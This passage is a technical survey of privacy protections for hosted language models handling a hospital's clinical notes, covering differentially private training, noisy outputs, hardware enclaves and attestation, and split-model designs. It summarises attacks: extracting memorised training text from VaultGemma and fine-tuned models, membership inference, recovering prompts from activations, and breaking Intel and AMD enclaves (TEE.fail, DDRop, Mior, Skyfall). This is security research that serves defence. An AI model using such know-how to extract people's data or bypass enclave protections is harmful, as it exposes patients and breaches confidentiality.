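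Differential privacy is not designed to prevent conclusions about people in general. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may charge a smoker more, whether or not she took part in the study. Similarly, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues don't consider it a violation of privacy if an observer learns from a database that smoking is linked to heart disease and can then make a better guess about any smoker. The smoker may well disagree, but preventing the harm would mean suppressing the finding. Differential privacy limits only the additional harm from having her record in the study.

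### Extracting text from VaultGemma

Google tested VaultGemma by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. Google found no memorisation in VaultGemma but some in every ordinary Gemma model. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that random samples contain mostly text that appears only once, which models rarely memorise.

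They instead used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which has a similar training recipe. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8%. In one example, it completed a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that it could hardly have guessed.

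Diwan and colleagues couldn't confirm that the passages were in VaultGemma's training data, which Google hasn't published. But the result is compatible with the guarantee, because five copies at ε = 2 already allow an output's probability to change by a factor of 22,000. They also asked the model for the contact details of people with common first names, and 2 of 200 answers matched real people. These matches are weaker evidence of memorisation, because a plausible name and employer can match somebody by chance.

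### Secrets repeated during fine-tuning

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, controlled how often each secret (an email address or phone number) appeared in the training data. They fine-tuned four models, each with 1 to 2 billion weights, on 75,000 ordinary examples and 800 secrets, repeating each secret between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before a secret and checked whether its output contained the secret.

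Without any protection, Llama 3.2 1B revealed 16.4% of the secrets that had five copies, 64.4% of those with ten and 94.7% of those with twenty. Gemma 2 2B revealed 88.1% of those with ten. VaultGemma, when fine-tuned without differential privacy, revealed 45.8% of the secrets with fifty copies. Its differentially private pretraining protects only the pretraining data, so a hospital that fine-tuned it on patients' notes would have to use differential privacy there too to protect them.

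Clipping the gradients without adding noise reduced leakage in some models but not others. It lowered Llama's leakage at twenty copies to 38.7%, but Llama still leaked every secret at fifty copies. For Gemma 3 1B, leakage at fifty copies rose from 61.7% to 83.3%.

With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded. The formal guarantee can't explain this for the most repeated secrets. Noor and colleagues protected each example separately, so a secret repeated fifty times has a combined ε of 250, which is too weak a bound to rule anything out. One explanation is that real attacks are much weaker than the worst case the definition allows for. Another is that the models learned less. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 47.4%, and VaultGemma's from 54.1% to 32.4%, no better than guessing among the three possible answers.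 Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell less, from 86.5% to 73.8%, and it didn't leak either.

### Membership attacks and large values of ε

An attacker may only want to know whether someone's record was in the training data, which is sensitive if, for example, all the records come from an HIV clinic. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi et al., 2026) tested such membership attacks on fine-tuned versions of Pythia 1B, a small open model. The table gives the average AUC of the strongest attack, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

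| Fine-tuning data | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the pretraining data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Different from the pretraining data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The attacker in these tests could compare the target with a second model trained in the same way on similar data. When the attacker had only the original Pythia model for comparison, the average AUC at ε = 8 fell to between 0.51 and 0.55.

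Marek and colleagues conclude that ε = 8 still leaves a practical risk and recommend values below 0.1. The evidence for the first point is stronger. At ε = 8, the definition allows an AUC of up to 0.9997, so 0.78 is well within the limit. At ε = 0.1, it allows at most about 0.525, provided that the training texts and the comparison texts differ only in whether the model trained on them. The measured 0.61 and 0.64 are above that limit. Either the two sets of texts differed in some other way that the attack picked up, or the training didn't achieve its stated ε. If the texts did differ in another way, that difference may also explain part of the apparent leakage at ε = 8.

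Some experiments use values of ε too large to give a meaningful guarantee. *Robust Privacy* (2026) reports DP-SGD runs with ε between 3 million and 115 million, and acknowledges that the formal guarantee "no longer carries quantitative meaning" at that scale. Such training may still block known attacks, but then the evidence for its safety comes from the attacks that researchers have tried. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, lists common pitfalls in applying differential privacy.

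A successful membership attack does not show which secrets an attacker could extract. In Noor and colleagues' experiments without noise, one recent membership score had an AUC of only 0.54 for predicting which secrets the models would reveal. A provider therefore has to test for extraction directly.

### More invented facts

Noise can also make a model's answers less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They then asked it to write articles on recent topics. They split its text into claims and used another model to check each claim against the original article.

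| Model | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On AI topics, which GPT-J mostly couldn't have known about beforehand, private fine-tuning removed most or all of the benefit. The models made up facts in place of the ones they had failed to learn. The automatic checker often disagreed with people, so Ramesh and colleagues also had students rate some of the claims. Among the better articles, the students found support in the source for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of those from the model with ε = 16.

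A hospital that relied on perplexity might miss this problem, because the private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one while getting more facts wrong. Ramesh and colleagues also varied how often each fact appeared, and found that private models needed several repetitions to learn a fact at all. Private training prevents the model from learning about a rare drug reaction that appears in one patient's notes, even though a doctor might want to know about it.

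### Adding noise to the answers

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* points out that a hosted model normally exposes only its outputs, not its weights, so the provider could instead train it as usual and add noise when the model answers.

One approach is to have many models vote on each token of an answer. Suppose the provider divides the patients into 100 groups and trains a separate model on each, so that each patient influences only one model. The system adds noise to the vote counts and picks the token with the highest total. If 80 models vote for "aspirin", the noise is unlikely to change the result. A name that only one model has memorised gets one vote and almost never wins.

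This works for one token, but a long answer uses much more of the privacy budget. Changing one patient's record can move a vote from one token to another, so the Laplace noise needs a scale of 2/ε. At ε = 1 per token, the largest noise among 50,000 possible tokens is typically about 20 votes, and "aspirin" still wins easily. But if the ε values are simply added, a 300-token answer has a total ε of 300. At ε = 0.1 per token, the total would be 30, but the largest noise would be about 200 votes, twice the number of models. Restricting the vote to a few tokens proposed by a public model would make the largest noise smaller, and tighter accounting would lower the total ε. Even so, every new question would use more of the budget, whereas a privately trained model can answer any number of questions without using more.

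A provider can also keep the records out of the weights and have the model look up relevant ones when it answers. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds noise to the similarity scores used to choose documents. In one setting with Google's Gemma 3 12B, lookup without noise gave 55% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 46%. With ε between 1 and 10, accuracy fell to about 40%, below the baseline. It recovered to between 52% and 55% only at ε = 100, where the formal guarantee is practically meaningless.

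### Why it can't hide the prompt

None of these methods protects the note the hospital sends today. *Robust Privacy* describes this gap as structural, since private training limits what a model memorises, but a user's input leaks because the output depends on it.

Applying the definition to the prompt would make the answer nearly useless, because the model would have to give almost the same answers whatever the note contained. If the model has to choose among 100 equally likely diagnoses, the highest accuracy that ε-differential privacy allows is e^ε / (e^ε + 99), which is 2.7% at ε = 1. Reaching 90% requires an ε of about 6.8, and an answer that accurate reveals the diagnosis to anyone who sees it.

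The hospital is entitled to see the answer, and mainly wants to hide the note from the provider and the cloud operator. It could add noise to the note before sending it, for example by randomly replacing some of the tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and an ε of 10 per token, the best such method keeps only 31% of the tokens and replaces the rest with random ones. Keeping 90% takes an ε of 13 per token, or 6,500 in total for a 500-token note. There seem to be no recent measurements of how this noise affects a current model's answers, but a doctor could make little use of a clinical note with two thirds of its words replaced at random, and a model probably couldn't either.

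Replacing words with similar ones preserves more of the meaning. "Chest pain" might become "thoracic ache", and the model could still give a sensible answer. But the provider could also tell that the patient has chest pain.

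## Secure partitioning: hardware enclaves and split models

With secure partitioning, the hospital lets the model read the note, but only inside a part of the machine that the operator can't see into. On current hardware, this protected part can run a whole language model only a few per cent slower than usual. But the hospital has to trust the chip makers, and researchers have broken their protections several times since 2025.

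### Isolation and memory encryption

A hardware enclave keeps even the operating system from reading its memory. The key that encrypts this memory stays inside the processor, so someone who tapped the memory's wires would get only ciphertext. The program works on unencrypted data inside the processor, so it runs at close to normal speed and needs none of the approximations that CKKS requires. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that an enclave has to disable debugging tools, which would otherwise let the operator pause the program and inspect it.

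*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares the main types of enclave. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A provider can move existing software into a protected virtual machine with few changes, but a flaw in any of that software could expose the note. Nvidia's H100 GPU also has a protected mode, which matters because a language model keeps its weights, activations and key-value cache in GPU memory.

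### How the hospital checks a distant machine

The details of attestation vary between manufacturers, but the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, the processor calculates a hash of the program, known as its measurement.
3. The enclave generates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the secret one.
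4. The hospital sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains this number, the measurement, the firmware version and the enclave's public key.
5. The hospital checks the signature and certificate, compares the measurement with that of an approved program, and encrypts the note with the enclave's public key.

If the operator swaps the program, the measurement changes and the hospital refuses to send anything. If the operator edits the report to show the old measurement, or inserts its own public key, the signature no longer matches. The random number stops the operator from reusing last month's report, and the firmware version lets the hospital reject machines with known flaws.

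### The note's path through the CPU and GPU

In one of the designs that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the CPU and the GPU each have an enclave. The note then takes this path:

1. An ordinary program on the server receives the encrypted note and passes it to the CPU enclave, which has no other connection to the outside.
2. The CPU enclave decrypts the note, prepares it for the model and encrypts it again with a key it shares with the GPU.
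3. The GPU decrypts the data in its private memory, runs the model and encrypts the output.
4. The CPU enclave decrypts the output and encrypts it for the hospital.

The weights arrive encrypted too, and the model provider's key service releases the decryption key only to an attested enclave. The CPU enclave should also check the GPU's attestation before sending anything to the GPU.

A GPU with built-in protection could work without a CPU enclave. If only the GPU had the key, the CPU could pass the ciphertext along without being able to read it.

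An accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) without built-in protection must be bridged to the CPU enclave. The hardware lets only the enclave use the connection between them, but the note crosses it unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight" and may allow some side-channel attacks. The provider can instead treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the enclave, but this gives attackers an operating system and its services to exploit.

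The hospital should also ask whether its note stays encrypted until it is inside the enclave. In a simpler arrangement, the cloud operator decrypts the note on arrival and then passes it to the enclave. The enclave then protects the provider's weights but not the note, though the service could still advertise that it uses confidential computing.

### Who checks the program

A matching measurement is useful only if someone has checked the approved program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that fetches the encrypted weights and the note, then runs the model. The loader contains no secrets, so the provider can publish its source code without revealing the weights.

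The hospital also needs to know that the running program came from that source code, because whoever compiles it could add a hidden way to copy notes. If the build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source gets the same file, so the hospital, or an auditor it trusts, can compile the program and compare the result with the published version. Otherwise, an analyst has to compare the program with its source code using specialised tools, which is harder.

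If an approved program turns out to have a flaw and the key service still accepts its measurement after a replacement is released, an attacker can start the old version in a genuine enclave, pass attestation and exploit the flaw. The key's owner therefore has to withdraw approval from old versions as well as approve new ones.

### Apple, Google and Meta

Apple, Google and Meta use similar protections for consumer AI services. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple publishes its server software for researchers to inspect and lists it in a public log, and its devices refuse to send data to a server whose software is not in the log. Users still have to trust Apple's hardware, because Apple designs the chips and operates the servers.

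Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own TPUs, and Google had the security firm NCC Group review it. Meta's Private Processing provides AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries. It uses processors from AMD and Nvidia, so the signatures on its attestation reports depend on companies other than Meta.

Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the research firm IDC, in which 18% were using confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting or testing it.

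### Measured overhead on current GPUs

Running a model inside an enclave adds little delay compared with homomorphic encryption.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4 to 8% throughput loss on Nvidia's H100, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. An unencrypted 300-token answer takes at least 2.3 seconds at the A100 memory speed used earlier, so an 8% slowdown would add about 0.2 seconds. The same answer would take about eight hours with Cachemir's homomorphic encryption.

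Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine, using the newer B200 with Intel's TDX. The overhead was about 1 to 3% with careful configuration, but standard inference software lost 30 to 40% of its performance because of avoidable settings. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low figures, though they also reported the larger losses from poor configuration.

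They trace the overhead to two sources. The first is a fixed delay on each operation that passes through the CPU, whatever the batch size. If this adds 0.5 milliseconds to a decoding step that takes 8 milliseconds for one user, the overhead is 6%, but if a step for a large batch takes 25 milliseconds, it is only 2%. The second is the encryption of traffic between GPUs that share a model. This overhead grows with the fraction of each step that the GPUs spend exchanging data. The speed of the GPU's own arithmetic, its energy use and its usable memory stay the same.

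Tests on other systems show a similar pattern. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on an H200 running Llama-3.1-8B, the overhead was high for small batches and short inputs but fell as batches and inputs grew. A hospital that sends one short note at a time to its own server would therefore see a higher percentage overhead than a customer of a busy shared service. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap in throughput between protected and unprotected modes. However, the larger of its two models reached maximum load with fewer simultaneous requests in protected mode, so a busy provider may need spare capacity.

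### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers published an attack that stole the signing key behind Intel's attestation. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory, and also controlled the server's operating system. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

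The attack exploited deterministic memory encryption, which always produces the same ciphertext when the processor writes the same value to the same address. Such encryption fails the indistinguishability game because an observer can recognise repeated values. The researchers matched ciphertexts to known values, recorded the processor signing a single report, and worked out the secret key from the values the processor had used.

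Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version supports up to a terabyte. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update could not change the memory encryption in existing processors.

### Why one stolen key affects other machines

The stolen key came from a fully updated Intel machine, so reports signed with it pass the usual checks. An attacker can copy the key to an ordinary server with no enclave and sign a report that contains the hospital's approved measurement. If the attacker can redirect the hospital's connection to this server, the hospital checks the report, finds a genuine signature and sends the note. The attacker doesn't need access to the machines that the hospital normally uses.

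The hospital's risk therefore depends on every machine whose signature it accepts. If there are 100,000 such machines and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of having its key stolen, the chance that at least one key is stolen in a year is about 9.5%. If the hospital accepts only 100 machines that it knows to be well guarded, the chance falls to 0.01%. Chuang and colleagues report that some services are introducing lists of accepted machines, or checks that a processor is in a secure data centre.

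A forged CPU report can also undermine the GPU's protection. The researchers presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, then ran GPU programs without protection and still passed the checks.

Intel's reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), restates that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of the company's protections. AMD's reply, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Both manufacturers assume that the data centre guards its servers, but many customers use enclaves because they don't want to trust whoever runs the data centre. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also note that RAND's advice for guarding the most dangerous models calls for enclaves that resist physical attacks, which Intel and AMD don't promise.

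### Attacks in 2026

Later attacks needed less access or gave the attacker more control. Three of them, published in September and November 2026, affect the protected virtual machines that clouds use for AI.

| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers could do |
|---|---|---|
| DDRop | Control of the server's software and one brief visit | Read protected memory and forge attestation on Intel's TDX |
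| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus an attached device such as a graphics card | Read and change protected memory and forge attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP |
| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | Read some protected data on AMD's SEV-SNP |

The hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines, and the BIOS is the firmware that starts the server. A malicious cloud operator could control both.

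De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built an interposer from $159 of parts that drops selected memory writes, so the processor later reads old data as if they were new. The old data still decrypt correctly, and the memory encryption on these servers has no way to tell whether data are the latest version, a property called freshness. The researchers used old data to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory.

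The attackers also gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one. The processor then signed the resulting false report with its genuine key, so they didn't need to steal the key. An optional, stricter mode of TDX doesn't prevent this forgery. Intel had already said that its memory encryption doesn't cover attacks that use an interposer to replay old data.

Mior doesn't require opening the server. XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains that the attack interferes with AMD's security processor while the processor sets up a table recording who owns each page of memory. The researchers made the processor write to a device they controlled instead of the server's memory, so part of the real table stayed blank even though the setup appeared to succeed. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), they could then read and change a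 protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They tested only one processor but believe that two earlier generations may also be vulnerable.

*SKYFALL* describes how protected data can remain in a processor's cache, where the hypervisor can recover it. The researchers obtained a disk-encryption key from a test machine, although they had modified the machine to pause at the right moment.

AMD treated these two attacks differently from TEE.fail. It listed fixes dated August 12 and planned to give server makers further firmware in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. A hospital should refuse servers without these updates. AMD sometimes fixes attacks that it considers out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for one that required physical access.

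### Side channels and relays

An operator may learn something even if the encryption is not broken. AMD's security bulletin *TDXRay* describes a tool that outside researchers built to trace which parts of memory a protected Intel machine uses. AMD considers such techniques already known and outside the scope of its own protection.

For a language model, these traces could reveal words. In Llama-3-8B, each token's row in the embedding table takes up 8 kilobytes, or two memory pages of the usual size. If the CPU looks up these rows, an operator who sees which pages it reads can tell which tokens are in the note. The program could hide this by reading the whole table for every token, but the table is about a gigabyte. Looking up the rows on a protected GPU keeps the lookups out of traces of the CPU's memory.

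Attestation can also fail if the hospital checks one machine but sends its note to another. Including the enclave's public key in the attestation report is meant to prevent this. But SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of linking an attestation report to an encrypted connection, and none stopped these relay attacks. The problem affects Meta's Private Processing, among other systems.

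An enclave is still useful to the hospital. In an ordinary cloud, an employee with administrator access might copy a note from memory with standard tools. With a patched enclave, the known attacks that reveal a whole note require physical access or a new flaw. The enclave therefore protects much better against a curious employee than against a cloud operator determined to break in.

### Slalom: masking the data

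Before GPUs had their own protection, designers tried to speed up enclaves by splitting the model. A small part ran in a CPU enclave, and an ordinary GPU did most of the arithmetic. In Slalom, a 2019 design by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, the GPU receives only masked data, which it multiplies by the weights.

The masking works because multiplication by weights is linear. As Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection*, f(X + r) = f(X) + f(r), where X is the data, r is a random mask and f is the multiplication. The earlier example of an encrypted matrix product shows how this works. The weights are (1, 2) and (3, 4), the secret data are (5, 6), and all arithmetic is modulo 100:

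1. The enclave chooses the random mask (70, 88) and calculates its product with the weights, (46, 62), in advance.
2. It adds the mask to the data and sends the result, (75, 94), to the GPU.
3. The GPU multiplies this by the weights and returns (63, 1).
4. The enclave subtracts (46, 62) and gets (17, 39), the correct product.

The pair (75, 94) reveals nothing about the data to the GPU, because every possible pair of secret numbers produces it under exactly one mask. The enclave must use a new mask each time, because the GPU could subtract two inputs that share a mask and get the difference between the secrets.

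Slalom shortens the wait by calculating the mask's product before the data arrive. It doesn't reduce the total work, because this calculation takes as much arithmetic as the multiplication it replaces. Slalom also lets the enclave check the GPU's answers with much less work than recalculating them, which helps against a malicious operator.

Masking doesn't work for nonlinear functions. For example, (x + r)² expands to x² + 2xr + r², and the term 2xr depends on the secret. The enclave therefore has to compute softmax, normalisation and SiLU itself. Each block of Llama-3-8B has about four groups of weight multiplications with such functions between them, so data would make about 128 round trips per token across the 32 blocks. A 300-token answer would take about 38,000 round trips.

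### Delta: a small protected model and a noisy remainder

In *All Rivers Run to the Sea* (2024), Niu, Ali and colleagues reduce this traffic with Delta, a method designed for images that sends data to the GPU only once. They observed that a few simple patterns capture most of the information in a network's early activations.

Take the numbers 10, 11, 9 and 10. Their average is 10, and the remainders are 0, 1, −1 and 0. The average describes the numbers fairly well, and because the remainders are small, a little noise is enough to hide them. Delta uses a more elaborate version of this split:

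1. The enclave runs the network's first layer and separates the main patterns from the remainder.
2. A small model in the enclave processes the main patterns.
3. The enclave adds Gaussian noise to the remainder and reduces each number to a single bit, which records whether it is negative.
4. An ordinary GPU processes these bits with a large model.
5. The enclave combines both models' outputs, so the GPU never sees the final prediction.

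In tests with the image network ResNet-18, the enclave did about 8% of the arithmetic. A batch of 32 images took 510 milliseconds when run entirely in an SGX enclave, 84 with Slalom and 20 with Delta.

Delta was also much more accurate than adding noise to all the activations. At ε = 1.4, it correctly classified 65.9% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, compared with 34.4% for the simpler method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the figures were 92.4% and 69.6%. Delta avoids most of the damage that noise does to a prompt because the most useful information stays inside the enclave.

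However, ε probably understates what the GPU could learn from one new image. Niu and colleagues' formula gives a lower ε because training examples are selected at random, but a single query is always processed. If training had selected each example with a probability of 10%, a stated ε of 1.4 would correspond to about 3.5 for one query.

Niu and colleagues found similar patterns in language models, but they tested accuracy only on images. Those results may not carry over to text, because a blurred photograph may still be easy to classify, while the meaning of a clinical note can depend on a single word such as "not".

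### CMIF: replacing words before they leave

CMIF, the 2025 system by Yu, Wang and colleagues, combines an enclave with differential privacy for language models. The enclave runs on the client's computer. It replaces some words with similar ones and looks up the embedding vector for each resulting token. A remote GPU runs the rest of the model without protection.

To replace a word, CMIF finds the 30 words closest in meaning, adds random noise to their similarity scores and picks the word with the highest resulting score. It always replaces the rarest 20% of tokens, which it treats as sensitive, and applies the procedure to other words 30% of the time.

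On a test of whether film reviews are positive, the accuracy of the small language model BERT fell from 90.5% to 82.7% at ε = 1 and to 84.5% at ε = 3. An earlier word-replacement method scored 75.0% and 76.8% at the same settings. On Llama models, CMIF took about 0.7 seconds longer than the same split without protection, an increase of 29 to 38%, and almost all of the added time came from the enclave.

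The privacy guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The ε applies to each word, so the total ε for a 500-word note could be in the hundreds. "Cancer" is a common word, so CMIF might not treat it as sensitive, and would then leave it unchanged at least 70% of the time.

The proof also appears to have a gap. Yu and colleagues state the guarantee for any two words in the vocabulary, but each word has its own list of substitutes. A server that receives "thoracic" can rule out every original word whose list doesn't contain it. Their definition doesn't allow any output to rule out a word, so the guarantee can hold only for words that share the same substitutes.

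CMIF's enclave mainly protects the provider's part of the model from the hospital. It does little to protect the note, because the note starts on the hospital's own computer. The word replacement determines what the server can learn about the note, and the server can also read the answer.

### What activations and exposed weights reveal

A provider might try to protect the note by running only the first few layers in an enclave and sending the activations to an ordinary GPU. This would fail because, as Nikolaou and colleagues found, someone who has the activations and can run those layers can recover the prompt token by token. Recovery is even easier from the embedding layer's output, because the attacker only has to match each row of numbers to a row in the model's embedding table.

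Niu and colleagues tested what an attacker could recover from Delta's remainder. Acting as the attacker, they trained a model to reconstruct images from the bits the GPU received, then checked whether the original network recognised the right kind of object in each reconstruction. There were 100 kinds of object, so random guessing would be correct 1% of the time.

| Information available to the attacker | Recognised correctly |
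|---|---|
| Remainder without noise | 6.75% |
| Remainder with noise at ε = 1.4 | 2.13% |
| No remainder | 1% |

Without noise, some reconstructions showed the outlines of objects. In another test, the attacker tried to tell whether an image was in the training data. When the attacker already had 10,000 training images, noise reduced its accuracy from 60% to 55%; random guessing would score 50%. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one attack of each type, and a stronger attack could reveal more.

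Splitting a model can also expose the weights. Slalom hides the note from the GPU but gives it the weights in readable form. As with Themis, the cloud operator could then copy the weights and search them for memorised patient records.

Some designs hide the weights too. Yu and colleagues describe SOTER, which multiplies weights by a secret number before sending them to the GPU. On its own, this preserves the ratios between the weights, so a thief would still learn a lot. TEESlice instead starts with a public model and trains separate private layers that stay in the enclave, so the GPU holds only public weights and nothing learned from the patients' records. The data that pass between the two parts still need masking.

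### A smaller trusted part or less exposed data

Putting less of the computation in the enclave leaves less code for the hospital to check, but more information reaches the untrusted processor.

| Design | Protected part | What the untrusted part can see |
|---|---|---|
| CPU and GPU enclaves | The whole model and its software | Ciphertext, message lengths and timing |
| Slalom | Everything except multiplication by weights | Weights and masked activations |
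| Delta | First layer and a small model | Large model's weights and noisy remainder |
| CMIF | Word replacement and embedding layer | Altered note, answer and remaining weights |

An auditor can read a small masking program line by line, but a protected virtual machine may contain an operating system, GPU drivers and a large library for running models. A mistake in any of them could expose the note. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise removing every component the enclave doesn't need and starting from an empty software image instead of a standard one.

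Splitting a model for speed makes less sense now that GPUs have their own protection. A well-configured H100 or B200 can run the whole model with 1 to 8% overhead, and the note never leaves the enclaves in readable form. Slalom's approach is still useful when the GPU lacks this protection, or when the hospital trusts the CPU's maker but not the GPU's. The hospital would have to accept the extra round trips, and the provider would have to accept that the cloud operator can copy the weights.

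## Whether the layers together bound what a system reveals

An enclave or homomorphic encryption can hide the hospital's note while the model runs, and training with differential privacy can limit what the answers reveal about earlier patients. A provider that used both would like to quote one bound for the whole system. Such a bound follows from five premises, but several of them are false in an ordinary deployment.

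### The argument

Consider an observer who wants to know whether a certain patient's records were in the fine-tuning data. The premises are:

1. Everything that leaves the system is either ciphertext or an output that somebody meant to release.
2. Every released output comes from a mechanism with a stated privacy loss.
3. The mechanism runs as specified, and its noise stays secret.
4. Somebody counts every release against the privacy budget.
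5. The observer has none of the decryption keys.

If all five hold, an observer with limited computing power learns at most what the total privacy loss allows, plus a negligible amount.

Ordinary differential privacy can't express this conclusion, because it has to hold against an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could decrypt everything, so a system that shows anyone a ciphertext of the records fails the definition, however much noise it adds to its outputs. In 2009, Mironov, Pandey and colleagues, in *Computational Differential Privacy*, gave a version that considers only efficient observers. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any efficient program A that looks at the output and answers 1 or 0:

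Pr[A(M(D)) = 1] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(M(D′)) = 1] + negl(κ)

Here κ is the security parameter, which sets the strength of the encryption, and negl(κ) shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in κ.

Let p be the probability that the observer answers "the patient was in the data" when the patient was in the data, and p′ the probability of the same answer when the patient was not.

1. Replace every ciphertext with an encryption of zeros. If the encryption is secure, this changes the observer's probability by at most some tiny amount ν.
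2. Remove the patient's records. Only the released outputs still depend on them, so the probability changes by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ.
3. Put the real ciphertexts back, which again changes the probability by at most ν.

Together these give p ≤ e^ε × p′ + δ + (1 + e^ε) × ν. With ε = 1 and ν = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the last term is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, far smaller than any δ in use.

If the observer also sees decrypted results, the first step needs the stronger guarantee, IND-CPAᴰ. For CKKS, this means flooding each result with noise before releasing it.

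Mironov and colleagues also define a stronger version, in which there must be an ordinary differentially private mechanism whose output no efficient observer can tell apart from the real system's. The system with zeros in place of the ciphertexts is such a mechanism when δ is 0. They proved that the stronger version implies the weaker one and left the converse open. Under both versions, the privacy losses of successive releases add up, as they do in ordinary differential privacy.

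### What encryption adds to the noise

The motivating example in the 2009 paper is two hospitals that want a statistic about their combined records without showing each other the records. Suppose each has a yes-or-no list covering the same 10,000 patients, and they use a secure protocol to count the patients on whom the lists differ. The protocol hides everything except the count. But if one hospital flips one entry in its list and runs the protocol again, the count rises or falls by one, which reveals the other hospital's entry for that patient. Repeating this for every patient reveals the whole list in about 10,000 further runs.

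Mironov and colleagues write that differential privacy addresses the separate question of "what is computed rather than how". Their remedy is to compute a noisy version of the count inside the secure protocol.

Encryption also makes the count more accurate. Without it, each hospital would have to randomise its own entries before sharing them. The resulting error grows with the square root of the list's length and would be on the order of 100 patients here. The 2009 protocol uses homomorphic encryption to add noise only to the total, so its error stays the same however long the lists are. According to the paper, later work by two of its authors showed that this gap in accuracy is unavoidable.

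### The premises in the hospital's case

Packet lengths and response times also leave the system, though they are neither ciphertext nor deliberate releases. They add no privacy loss for the training records beyond the training's ε, because a privately trained model's answer, including its length, depends on those records only through the weights. That ε does not cover today's note. If the service pads every answer to one of four sizes and fixes the timing, the 2ⁿ bound applies, and an outsider's chance of guessing the diagnosis rises at most fourfold per answer.

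Memory traffic is harder to control. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, ran language models in an enclave to answer questions from a private database. An observer who saw which records the system fetched could identify the relevant one 63% of the time. This fell to 5% when the system read every record for every question. The extra work rose from 233% for 10 records to 2,567% for 80, and Duddu and He consider the method impractical beyond about 100,000 records.

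Private training puts a stated bound on what the answers reveal, but only about records used in the training. If the model can also look up other patients' files, no privacy mechanism limits what the answers reveal about those files. There is also no bound on what the answers reveal about the model's weights. Trieu and colleagues argue that encrypted inference leaves model theft about as easy as before, because the customer decrypts the same answers. They tested whether private training would help by training a copy of a small engine-sensor network on the network's answers. The copy was 9.7 percentage points less accurate than the original with the least noise, and 2.4 points less accurate with the most. In this test the noise mainly made the original worse, although they present it as an obstacle to theft.

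Noise doesn't protect anyone if an observer can learn its value. If the hospital publishes a count of 43.2 and an observer learns that the noise was 2.2, they can subtract it to get the true count, 41. The provider also has an incentive to leave the noise out, because its model would be more accurate without it and a customer can't easily tell whether it was added.

Nobody can count all the releases. Suppose three organisations each train a model with ε = 2 on data that includes the same patient's records. They may not know that they share a patient. Each keeps to its own budget, but the combined ε is 6, which allows an observer's odds to rise by a factor of about 400.

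Whether an observer has the keys depends on which secret is being protected. The hospital has the key to its own answers, so only the private training, not the encryption, limits what the clerk learns when looking up a neighbour. The model provider already has the training records in readable form, so neither layer hides them from it.

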